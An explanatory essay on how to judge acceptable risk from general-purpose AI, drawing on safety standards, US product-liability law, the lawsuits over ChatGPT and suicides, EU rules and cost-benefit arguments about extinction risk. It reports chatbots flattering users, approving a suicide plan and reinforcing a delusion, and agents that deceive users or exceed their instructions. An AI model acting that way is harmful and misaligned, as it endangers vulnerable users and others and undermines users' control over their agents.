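# Criteria for acceptable risk in deploying general-purpose AI systems

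## What makes a risk acceptable, and what is different about general-purpose AI?

An acceptable risk is one that someone may rightly impose on other people. Engineers, doctors and regulators rely on the idea because almost every useful product can injure somebody, and a ban on all danger would rule out cars, medicines and mains electricity. A general-purpose AI system can do many different tasks, and its developer releases it without one fixed intended use. The large language models behind chatbots and software agents are the main example. Releasing such a system exposes its users to possible harm, along with the people they deal with and some people who have never heard of it. The ethics and practice of risk is an older subject that addresses which of these exposures are permissible, but its methods were developed for products with a known purpose.

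### The basic terms

Safety engineers use a fairly settled set of terms. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines them for the committees that draft international safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. For example, a pan of boiling water on a stove is a hazard, and a scald is a harm. The risk is larger if a toddler is in the kitchen. Turning the pan's handle to the wall reduces the risk, and whatever risk remains is the residual risk.

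The probability of harm depends partly on exposure, and in this respect AI differs from most machinery. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) follows disaster research in dividing risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, which is how susceptible the exposed people are. It points out that even a minimal hazard can mean a high risk when exposure is high. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations, laboratory testers would probably never see it, but at a hundred million conversations a day it would happen about a hundred times daily.

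Guide 51's definition of harm also excludes some of the harms that many people fear from AI. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, notes that debates about AI safety often include discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli would keep the established focus on physical and psychological harm but include the wider harms in a safety assessment wherever there is a causal link.

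"Acceptable" is the most troublesome of these terms. Guide 51 treats it as a synonym of "tolerable" and defines both as the level of risk accepted in a given context based on the current values of society. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes the two. Tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it, and continuing to reduce it where possible. A risk is acceptable when "we are prepared to take it pretty well as it is".

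Both definitions start from what people are willing to live with, which is an unreliable guide. People put up with risks because they do not know about them, cannot avoid them, or have nobody to complain to. Acceptance is a fact about behaviour, so it does not settle whether a risk is acceptable, which is a judgment about what one party may do to another. If millions of people use a chatbot, they accept its risks, or at least the ones they know of. Their use does not show that the developer was entitled to impose those risks, least of all on people who do not use the chatbot.

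### Who decides, who gains and who bears the harm

In many technical fields, "risk" means an expected value, the probability of a bad event multiplied by a measure of its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives an example that shows why calculating this value does not settle whether a risk is acceptable. One option exposes a single person to a 0.9 probability of death, and the other exposes each of a hundred people to a probability of 0.01. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a rule of minimising expected deaths requires the first. Many people would think it deeply wrong to concentrate the danger on one person, but the expected number of deaths does not reflect how the danger is distributed.

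Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the relation between the people involved. A climber who goes up a cliff alone takes a risk, while a factory that stores explosives beside a school imposes one on others. The encyclopedia entry suggests starting from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, which holds unless something overrides it. Something often must, since otherwise any resident could forbid everyone else to drive in town. The entry calls the question of when other considerations rightly override this right the exemption problem, and each criterion of acceptable risk is in effect a proposed answer to it.

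*Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026) uses a model from the ethics of risk with three roles: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the person exposed. One person can hold several roles, and the climber holds all three. Seven questions help to show how the roles relate. How far do the exposed people also benefit? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair, and could redistribution or compensation make it less unfair? How far do the exposed people decide on their own exposure? Do they have the relevant information, and are there some who cannot be informed or included? Does the decision-maker profit from other people's exposure?

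Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) apply the same roles to AI, with self-driving taxis as one of their cases. The passenger chooses the ride and benefits from it, while pedestrians and cyclists have no choice about sharing the road with the car. People who cannot decide about a risk depend on those who can, and Douglas and colleagues argue that this dependence is itself a moral concern because it leaves people open to domination by the decision-maker.

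With a general-purpose system, the people who decide on a risk, benefit from it and bear it overlap even less. The developer decides and benefits. Paying users also benefit and bear some of the risk, but they have at least chosen to use the product. If a fraudster uses the system to write a convincing letter and a pensioner loses her savings, she gained nothing from that use and had no say in it, and nobody could have identified her beforehand to inform her. The answers to most of the seven questions are unfavorable in her case, however small the probability of the harm was.

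Expertise in probability therefore cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable. The Health and Safety Executive based its document on the principle that final judgments belong to the people who bear the risk, with the best technical advice they can get, and that society should decide through public discussion, representative institutions and the courts. Its example is a dam, which endangers the people living below it while people further away share the benefits. Habli reduces this to two questions any assessment must answer: acceptable to whom, and given what else?

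### How safety engineers reach a verdict

Guide 51 also sets out a procedure, which can be illustrated with an electric kettle. The maker first identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as small children, and anyone else the product affects. The maker then defines the intended use, which means use in line with the information supplied with the product or, if there is none, with generally understood patterns of usage. For a kettle, the intended use is boiling water. The maker must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the supplier does not intend but can readily predict from human behaviour, such as overfilling the kettle or heating soup in it.

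Once the uses are settled, the maker lists the hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, such as scalding water, live current, or a cord within a toddler's reach. For each hazard, the maker estimates how likely and severe the harm is and compares the result with a criterion of tolerable risk, sometimes by looking at similar products. If the risk is too high, the maker reduces it and repeats the process.

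The first choice for reducing a risk is a safer design, followed by guards and protective devices, and then instructions to the user, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. For example, a jug that lifts off its base has no trailing cord to pull, while a warning about the cord helps only if somebody reads it.

The whole procedure depends on the intended use. Hazards arise from particular activities, and the probability of harm depends on who does them, how often and where. The guide notes, for example, that a workplace allows training and supervision that a home does not. Without a specified use, there is little to estimate and no context for judging whether the estimated risk is tolerable.

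### Why the procedure stalls

Nobody can fill in that entry properly for a general-purpose AI system. Habli attributes this partly to developers, who often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context. They are selling breadth, and the same model may draft a wedding speech, explain a blood test and write code for a water company within the same minute.

Even a developer who wanted to write the list would struggle. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews each stage of risk management and identifies several unresolved problems at this one. What the most capable systems can do depends on the context, on how users phrase their requests and on which tools and other software someone has connected. Methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The product also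 changes after it leaves the developer. Other companies fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) and build it into their own products, which blurs the line between user and producer. There is no standard way to list who depends on whose component or who is responsible for how the components work together.

Updates also complicate the timing of risk assessment. Standards call for setting scope and objectives early and recommend revising them later. A developer that changes a model after release, or gives it access to a new tool, has changed the system that was originally assessed.

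The knowledge needed to assess risk is also split between the deployer and the developer. A hospital that adopts a general-purpose model knows what it wants the model for, but Habli observes that such deployers often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely harm is. The developer has that access but does not know about the hospital ward where the model will be used.

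Like general-purpose AI, many ordinary products have open-ended uses, but the hazards of a kitchen knife, for example, are few, widely understood and unchanged after the sale. Guide 51 does allow for products without a stated purpose by falling back on patterns of usage, which a developer can observe in its own records. This works reasonably well for common uses but badly for rare and severe ones, which may leave no pattern until after the harm. It does not work at all where the developer cannot see what users are doing.

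The other option is to divide the system into uses and assess each separately. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends something close to this, with "use-case profiles" for sectors such as finance and health care. Dividing by use is probably the best fix available, and it may be enough where one use dominates. But it can miss diffuse harm, which arises from the sum, similarity or interaction of many uses, so every use could pass its assessment even if the total risk were unacceptable.

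### A narrow case: acne in Utah

Judging whether a risk is acceptable is much easier when an AI system has a fixed use, as a pilot in Utah shows. In October 2026 the state allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue first prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the pilot lasts one year and covers only treatments applied to the skin. The system can choose only from a short list of them. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes how oversight loosens in three stages. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

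Each step of Guide 51 can be applied here. The users are people with acne, and the intended use can be stated in one sentence. A dermatologist could quickly list most of the hazards: a bad skin reaction, a treatment that clashes with a patient's history, a lesion that is not acne. The stages also make statistical sense. If physicians found no serious error in 500 independent cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below about 0.6 per cent, provided that later patients resembled the earlier ones. That assumption is fair for acne patients choosing among the same few treatments, but it fails for a general-purpose system, because 500 sound answers about cooking are little evidence that the next answer, about drug doses, will be sound.

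Even when an AI system's use was limited to routine prescription renewals, officials and doctors in Utah disagreed about who should decide whether to allow it. In January 2026, the state had agreed to an earlier pilot in which an AI system from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. In a letter that April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), promising the board more involvement in vetting. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant such an agreement alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry.

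### Release is several decisions

A developer of a general-purpose system imposes risk at more than one stage, and each stage exposes different people. During internal use, only the developer's staff run the system, for instance to write software or do research. Outsiders may still be harmed if the system takes harmful actions over the internet or if someone steals a copy, and they usually will not know the system exists. Under restricted access, selected customers or testers can also use the system, and the developer can identify them, monitor their use and cut them off.

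General release opens the system to anyone who signs up. The system still runs on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can filter requests, correct faults and, as a last resort, switch it off. The developer gives up this control by publishing open weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

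An argument that justifies one of these steps may therefore fail for the next. A filter on the developer's servers lowers the residual risk of general release but has almost no effect once the weights are public. A substantial update to a released system raises the question of acceptable risk again, because it exposes existing users to a system that nobody had assessed when they signed up.

### The criteria on offer

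Societies have answered the exemption problem in several ways. One is to separate inherent harm, which nobody can remove from a product without losing the use people want, from added harm, which comes from a defect, design choice or omission that the maker could have fixed. Another is to permit a risk if the benefits outweigh it. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants use risk thresholds, which are stated limits on how probable a harm of a given severity may be. Many AI developers instead assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a chosen baseline such as existing tools or rival models. Some people hold that a risk is acceptable only if those exposed to it agree, or at least could not reasonably object.

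## Does it matter whether a harm is inherent in a technology or added to it?

American courts use the difference between inherent and added harm to decide when a seller must pay for an injury. The classic source is section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), which summarises the law on defective products and was written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints the section with some of its official comments. Under the section, a seller is strictly liable for physical harm from a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", which means the seller must pay even if it took every possible care.

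"Unreasonably" is the difficult word, since nobody can make sugar safe for every diabetic. In comment i, the Institute defined a product as unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. Good whiskey does not meet that test, even though it makes people drunk and is especially dangerous to alcoholics, but whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil does. Similarly, good butter is not unreasonably dangerous even though it may lead to heart attacks, but butter contaminated with poisonous fish oil is.

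The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (2002) reproduces comment k, which deals with products that nobody yet knows how to make safe. The comment's example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which fairly often did serious damage. Untreated rabies kills, so selling the vaccine was justified. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives a proper warning.

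US food law applies a similar distinction to poisonous substances. If someone added the substance, the regulator only has to show that it "may" make the food injurious, which courts read as a reasonable possibility of injury. If nobody added it, the regulator must show that the food would "ordinarily" injure people. The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Anderson Seafoods, Inc* (1980) gives the example of caffeine, which is an added substance in cola but not in coffee.

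The law on sports injuries draws a similar distinction between inherent and added risks. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a case about an injury in an informal game of touch football, the Supreme Court of California used skiing to explain its reasoning. A ski resort has no duty to flatten moguls, the bumps on a ski run, because they are part of the sport even though they injure people, but it must keep its towropes in working order. In general, a defendant need not remove the risks inherent in a sport but must take care not to increase them.

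### The moral reasons behind the distinction

One reason to treat added harm more severely is that it is avoidable. The distiller could have removed the fusel oil and still sold whiskey. Leaving it in may have saved some money, but the drinker it poisoned got nothing in return for the danger. Added harm therefore seems to benefit only the maker, while somebody else bears the injury.

Inherent harm, by contrast, cannot be removed without losing a benefit. A ban on the old rabies vaccine would have prevented the injuries it caused, but people bitten by rabid dogs would have died. This is a good reason not to call the vaccine defective, though only because the benefit was so large. Even when a harm is inherent, whether to accept it depends on how it compares with the benefit.

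The Supreme Court of California based the duty on the nature of the activity and the relationship between the parties rather than on awareness of the risk, so that the duty would not vary with what each injured person knew. Awareness still sounds like the strongest reason to treat inherent and added harms differently, because people know roughly what they risk when they drink whiskey or ski over moguls, and nobody knowingly agrees to fusel oil. But under the court's rule, a novice who falls on a mogul has no claim even if she had never heard of moguls, and a skier who knows that a resort neglects its towropes can still sue when one fails. Similarly, every driver knows that other people drive carelessly, but knowing this does not excuse them.

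The court's argument seems right for added harm, because knowing about someone's negligence should not make it acceptable. It is less convincing for inherent harm, because the novice bears a risk she neither knew of nor chose. People outside the activity, such as a pensioner whom a fraudster cheats with an AI-written letter, have not accepted any risk.

### Problems with the distinction

The line between inherent and added harm shifts as technology improves. Comment k covers products that are unsafe "in the present state of human knowledge". Manufacturers now know how to make rabies vaccines by growing the virus in cell cultures, and these vaccines are far safer than those made from animal nerve tissue. A company that sold the old vaccine today where the new one was available would be adding harm, even though selling the old one in 1965 was blameless.

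This gives any industry that does most of its own safety research an incentive to do less of it. A developer that spends little on making its systems safer can honestly report that nobody knows how to do it. The fair comparison is with what a serious research effort would have found, although that is much harder for a court or regulator to establish than what was on the market.

Whether a harm counts as inherent also depends on how one describes the product. In *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012), a woman who had fractured her wrist on a bumper car ride sued the amusement park, and the Supreme Court of California extended the rule about inherent risks from sports to such rides. Bumps are inherent if the activity is bumping into other people, but if it is driving a small electric car around a floor, the owner could avoid most head-on bumps by sending all the cars in one direction. Similarly, a company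 can describe its chatbot as a tool for answering questions or as a companion that always takes the user's side, and the second description makes a good deal of flattery part of the product. Courts can resist this by asking whether a precaution would really alter the activity, but someone still has to define the activity, and the seller has an interest in how it is defined.

An inherent harm can also be too great to impose. In 1965 the Institute put good tobacco in the same class as good whiskey because the dangers of smoking came from the tobacco itself. It was right about the source of the danger, but cigarettes went on to kill millions of people. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1997, extracts also reprinted in InDret) says more explicitly that courts have generally not held sellers liable merely for selling a dangerous category of product, such as alcohol, firearms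 or above-ground swimming pools, and have left legislatures and agencies to decide whether such products should be on sale. Finding that a harm is inherent therefore leaves another institution to decide whether it is acceptable.

Some legal scholars would hold sellers to a stricter standard. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, argued against comment k and for strict liability for risks that come from a product's design or nature. Such a rule would make the seller pay for unavoidable injuries without requiring a ban. The seller can pass the cost on in the price, so that the people who benefit from the product share the losses of the people it hurts.

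Risk managers use "inherent" differently. To them, inherent risk is usually the risk that exists before any safeguards, and residual risk is what remains after them. A bank's auditors might say that an AI system has a high inherent risk of leaking customer data, even if an engineer could stop the leak in an afternoon without losing any function. In the sense used here, that harm would be added. Readers therefore can't tell which harms were unavoidable from a developer's statement that it has addressed a model's "inherent risks".

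### Four AI harms

The food law's contrast between nature and human action does not help with AI as it stands, because people made every part of a language model and all of its harms would count as added. The useful question, as with whiskey, is whether the developer could remove the harm and keep the use that people want.

**False statements** are partly inherent at present, because a language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next and can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Developers can lower the error rate, for instance by connecting the model to a search engine or training it to admit uncertainty, but nobody has built a general-purpose system that never errs. Doctors and encyclopedias make mistakes too. How a developer handles the remaining errors is the added part. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that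 the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that was keeping her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's claim that inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. If a chatbot declined to plan a withdrawal from anti-seizure drugs and sent the user to a doctor, users would lose far less help than if it refused every medical question.

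Flattery of users is a good example of added harm. Models learn some of it from human writing, but developers can increase it by training on users' approval, since people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering, and ChatGPT remained usable. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight US states that sued the company in October 2026 treat the flattery and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users and make them dependent.

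Treating all of a model's flattery as added is sensible if the developer contributed any of it, even if some came from the training text and was nobody's choice. The Fifth Circuit applied the same rule to swordfish, which contain mercury from both the natural environment and industrial pollution. The seller wanted the court to count only the share that people had demonstrably added. The court held that if people had contributed any of the mercury, all of it counted as added, partly because the shares may be impossible to prove. On the seller's view, a fish with 0.99 parts per million of natural mercury and 0.99 from human sources would be legal, at nearly twice the level that the trial court had found safe. Flattery raises the same problem of proof, because no one can measure how much came from the training text and how much from the developer's reward scheme.

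Some users want a system that agrees with them, and a lonely person may use one mainly for its warmth. Developers can remove much of the false praise without removing kindness, but probably not all of it, and they will disagree about where false praise ends and kindness begins.

**Dangerous knowledge that also serves research** is closer to the rabies vaccine. A model that can explain how a virus evades the immune system can help a vaccine designer, but some of the same explanation could help a person who wants to make the virus worse, and removing the knowledge would remove both uses. Many of the unavoidably unsafe drugs that comment k describes can legally be sold only to physicians or on prescription. The danger is inherent in the drug, but selling it to everyone is a choice. In the same way, if a developer could give the riskiest biological help only to laboratories whose identity it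 had checked, the extra danger from offering it to the whole public would be added harm. The checks would inconvenience researchers, and a scientist without an institution might lose access altogether. The people endangered by a misused pathogen are mostly not users, so the ordinary buyer's expectations are a poor guide to how much risk they should have to bear.

**Agents that exceed their instructions** fit the distinction between inherent and added harms least well. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or running programs, with little supervision. The October complaints cover agents that commit computer crimes or deceptively act against the user's intention, and Bernard and Hendrix note that Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. No customer wants a disobedient agent, so the behaviour resembles fusel oil, an unwanted impurity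 in spirits. But unlike the distiller, the developer may not know how to remove it. Current training methods reduce such behaviour without reliably eliminating it.

A developer can restrict the agent, for example by requiring confirmation before a payment or blocking access to files that the task does not need. Each restriction removes some risk, but some also remove what people are paying for, which is not having to watch the agent. If a restriction prevents a harm with little loss of convenience, that harm is added. The remaining risk is inherent in highly autonomous agents for now. Under comment k, the seller must then warn of this known risk, and the product must be useful enough to justify it, which is harder to show for an agent that books restaurants than for a rabies vaccine.

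### Two tests for a defective design

Courts have turned the distinction into two tests of whether a design is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, which comes from comment i, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the dangers of a design against its advantages. In the *Restatement (Third)*'s version of this test, the injured person must normally show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it.

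The expectations test is simple to apply to a lawnmower that explodes, but it is weaker for a new technology, about which people have few settled expectations. It also has a perverse effect, because if newspapers report enough chatbot disasters, ordinary people will expect them and a bad design will pass more easily. The risk-utility test avoids this problem but needs expert evidence about how else the developer could have built the system, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

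California, where most of the important AI cases are, lets a plaintiff rely on either test. Its Supreme Court also eased the second in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) by requiring the maker to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury.

### The chatbot suicide lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The family's law firm, Edelson (2026), lists claims of wrongful death, design defect, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive business practices. The parents allege, among other things, that the chatbot discouraged their son from confiding in his family. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they frame their strict-liability claim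 in terms of what an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI has denied responsibility, saying that Adam misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

The first answer is weak under Guide 51, the safety standard that requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. A teenager telling a chatbot about his despair is about as foreseeable as a child reaching for a kettle. The second answer matters more because it bears on whether the safeguards worked and what caused the death. Suicide usually has several causes, and no court has yet tested the allegations in Raine's case at trial.

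Many more families followed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the motion to consolidate them concerned deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. One was Zane Shamblin, 23. When he indicated to ChatGPT at about 4 a.m. that he was going to end his life, it replied with an approving farewell. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated the first dozen or so cases so that one court could handle their shared questions. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* notes that they arose from GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update OpenAI had withdrawn.

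*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports 33 coordinated suits as of 1 December 2026, now before Judge Ethan Schulman. A recent one concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. His father alleges that ChatGPT drew the boy into dark philosophical conversations and neither ended them nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself. The father recalls that the family had felt he was "totally safe", which almost matches the wording of the consumer-expectations test.

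Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiffs need to propose a better design. This could be a system that ends conversations about suicide, tells a parent or hands the user to a human counsellor. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, so at least some alternatives were feasible. But a system that alerts parents too readily will expose private conversations and may discourage unhappy teenagers from saying anything, and one that ends conversations too readily will hinder novelists who write about suicide.

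Any system willing to talk to hundreds of millions of people about their lives will talk to some who are suicidal, and may sometimes respond badly. That risk is inherent in the technology. A chatbot that validates a plan to die, or tries to keep a distressed boy talking, poses a different problem. If the plaintiffs prove that design choices produced this conduct, the harm will be much more like an injury from a ski resort's neglected towrope than a fall on a mogul, which is part of skiing.

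Before the court reaches that question, it must decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because strict liability applies to products and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The San Francisco Focal still described this as a central question at the start of December. A federal judge in Florida had faced it earlier, in a suit by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after using a companion chatbot from Character.AI. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed, as Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* describes, and treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) identifies a broader move in this direction, with courts asking whether a particular feature works like a product component or a safety mechanism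 rather than whether all software is a product. That approach suits general-purpose systems because their features vary widely.

One of the coordinated cases shows why the ordinary user is too narrow a reference point. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had spent months reinforcing his delusion that she was a threat. She had not chosen the product and would not have seen a warning on his screen. A separate federal suit concerns the same deaths, and in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt it in favour of the state case. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, part of the reason was that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew of, and the risk that users will harm others may differ from the risk that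 they will harm themselves. A developer of a general-purpose system would therefore need to consider many separate warnings.

The eight states, by contrast, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. If this is true, it weakens any defence that families knew the risks.

### The new European rules

The European Union has settled part of the argument by legislation. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly makes software a product, including AI systems, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, though an older chatbot can come under it if its developer modifies it substantially. The preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A developer may therefore argue that a harmful reply is information,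 but the obvious response is that the claim concerns the software that produced the reply.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, except that low expectations do not excuse a dangerous product. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's particular group of users, and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. A claimant does not have to propose a better chatbot design, although evidence that one was possible would help. A product is not defective merely because a better version appeared later.

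The directive also adjusts the moving boundary between inherent and added harm. Unless a member state has removed the defence, a maker can still defend itself by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. For software, the relevant knowledge is no longer fixed at release. If the developer keeps control through updates, it can be liable for defects that arise later, including those caused by its failure to supply a security update. A company that runs a model on its own servers therefore cannot rely on what it knew at launch.

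Courts can order developers to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the defrauded pensioner would get nothing. The rules also would not cover harm that arises only from many uses combined, because each claimant must link a personal loss to a defect in a product.

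## When do the benefits justify the risk?

Under cost-benefit analysis, a risk is acceptable if the expected gains outweigh the expected losses and no other available option does better. The analyst lists the options and the possible outcomes of each, estimates how probable each outcome is, and gives it a value on a common scale, usually money. The analyst then multiplies each value by its probability, adds up the results to get an expected value for each option, and chooses the option with the highest.

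Whether the benefits of releasing a system justify the risk depends on which alternatives are considered. Suppose a company has built a chatbot feature that gives medical advice. It expects the feature to prevent 40 deaths a year by sending people to hospital in time, and to cause 10 by wrongly reassuring others. Its engineers could cut the 10 to 2, but they need three months. Over two years, releasing the feature now and never fixing it would save a net 60 lives, waiting for the fix would save 66 or 67, and releasing now and installing the fix in three months would save 74. Waiting is the best choice only if the third option is left out. But the third option would also cause two or three deaths that waiting would avoid.

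Economists compare deaths with money using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Jones (2025) reports in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that US government agencies routinely use a value of about $10 million or more.

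### The Hand formula

American courts apply a small part of this reasoning to negligence. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank, Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner has a duty to take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss, or B < P × L.

A software agent that pays a firm's bills might have a 1 per cent chance each year of sending $5 million to a fraudster, which is an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A confirmation step that costs $20,000 in staff time would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent and the expected loss to $10,000. The step costs less than the $40,000 it saves, so leaving it out would be negligent. Adding a full-time reviewer for $60,000 could save at most the remaining $10,000, so the formula does not require one.

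The formula assesses one precaution at a time, so it cannot show whether anyone should run payment agents at all. The remaining $10,000 of expected loss falls on whoever is harmed.

### What past choices reveal

Because it is hard to price every benefit, an analyst might instead look at the risks that society has already accepted in return for benefits. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes this approach as an attempt to extract preferences from data on past decisions. The best-known example is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), by the engineer Chauncey Starr. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure with benefits, which he measured by what people spent on a voluntary activity or by what an involuntary one added to their incomes. For similar benefits, people accepted about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from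 involuntary ones, such as the use of electric power. The accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify about eight times the risk.

Starr wanted to judge new technology by the risks people had accepted in the past. He counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt conventional power station and used that figure as a criterion for nuclear power. If people also accepted about a thousand times more risk from AI they chose to use than from AI imposed on them, a developer would owe far more protection to a pensioner who could lose her savings to an AI-written scam letter than to the users who chose its chatbot.

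Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues doubted that past behaviour shows what risks people find acceptable. A method that treats existing risks as acceptable will tend to approve whatever society already tolerates, including risks that people do not know about or cannot avoid. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) reports their survey of 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, who rated 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally thought current risks were too high. They also saw little relation between an activity's risk and its benefit, so existing risk levels did not match a trade-off they would endorse. Starr was right that people would accept more risk for more benefit, but how much more depended on several features besides voluntariness, including how new the risk was and how well the people exposed to it understood it.

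### Expected deaths from a release

In cost-benefit terms, even a tiny chance of killing everyone is a large expected loss. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) considers a new AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". At $10 million a life, the expected loss is $80 billion. Under the Hand formula, a developer would be obliged to take any precaution that eliminated this risk for less than $80 billion.

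Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Häggström cites an estimate that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. If they count equally, the same one-in-a-million chance means an expected loss of 10 billion lives. He thinks the figure of 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today deserves very serious weight, but he is not prepared to call a release wrong on that basis alone, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

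### The Faust parameter

A person can also skip most of the arithmetic and state how much risk the benefits would be worth. In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". A 2 per cent risk of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people alive would mean 160 million expected deaths.

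In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explains that a number readers had taken for a forecast described how much risk would be worth taking. His separate forecast was about the same. He put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent, with a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

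Häggström restates the parameter more broadly, as the risk of extinction above which someone would want to halt AI development. The possible benefits to weigh against that risk then include cures and wealth as well as answers.

Häggström gives no number of his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He also warns against accepting the full 2 per cent risk for each new model, because the risks would accumulate. A Faust parameter also reflects only one person's curiosity and fear of death, and it gives that person no authority to risk anyone else's life.

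### Superintelligence as surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom spent much of his career warning about human extinction, yet he has made the argument that would justify the highest risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch AI far more capable than people, counting only the interests of people now alive. Critics often compare such a launch to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to risky surgery for a fatal condition, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

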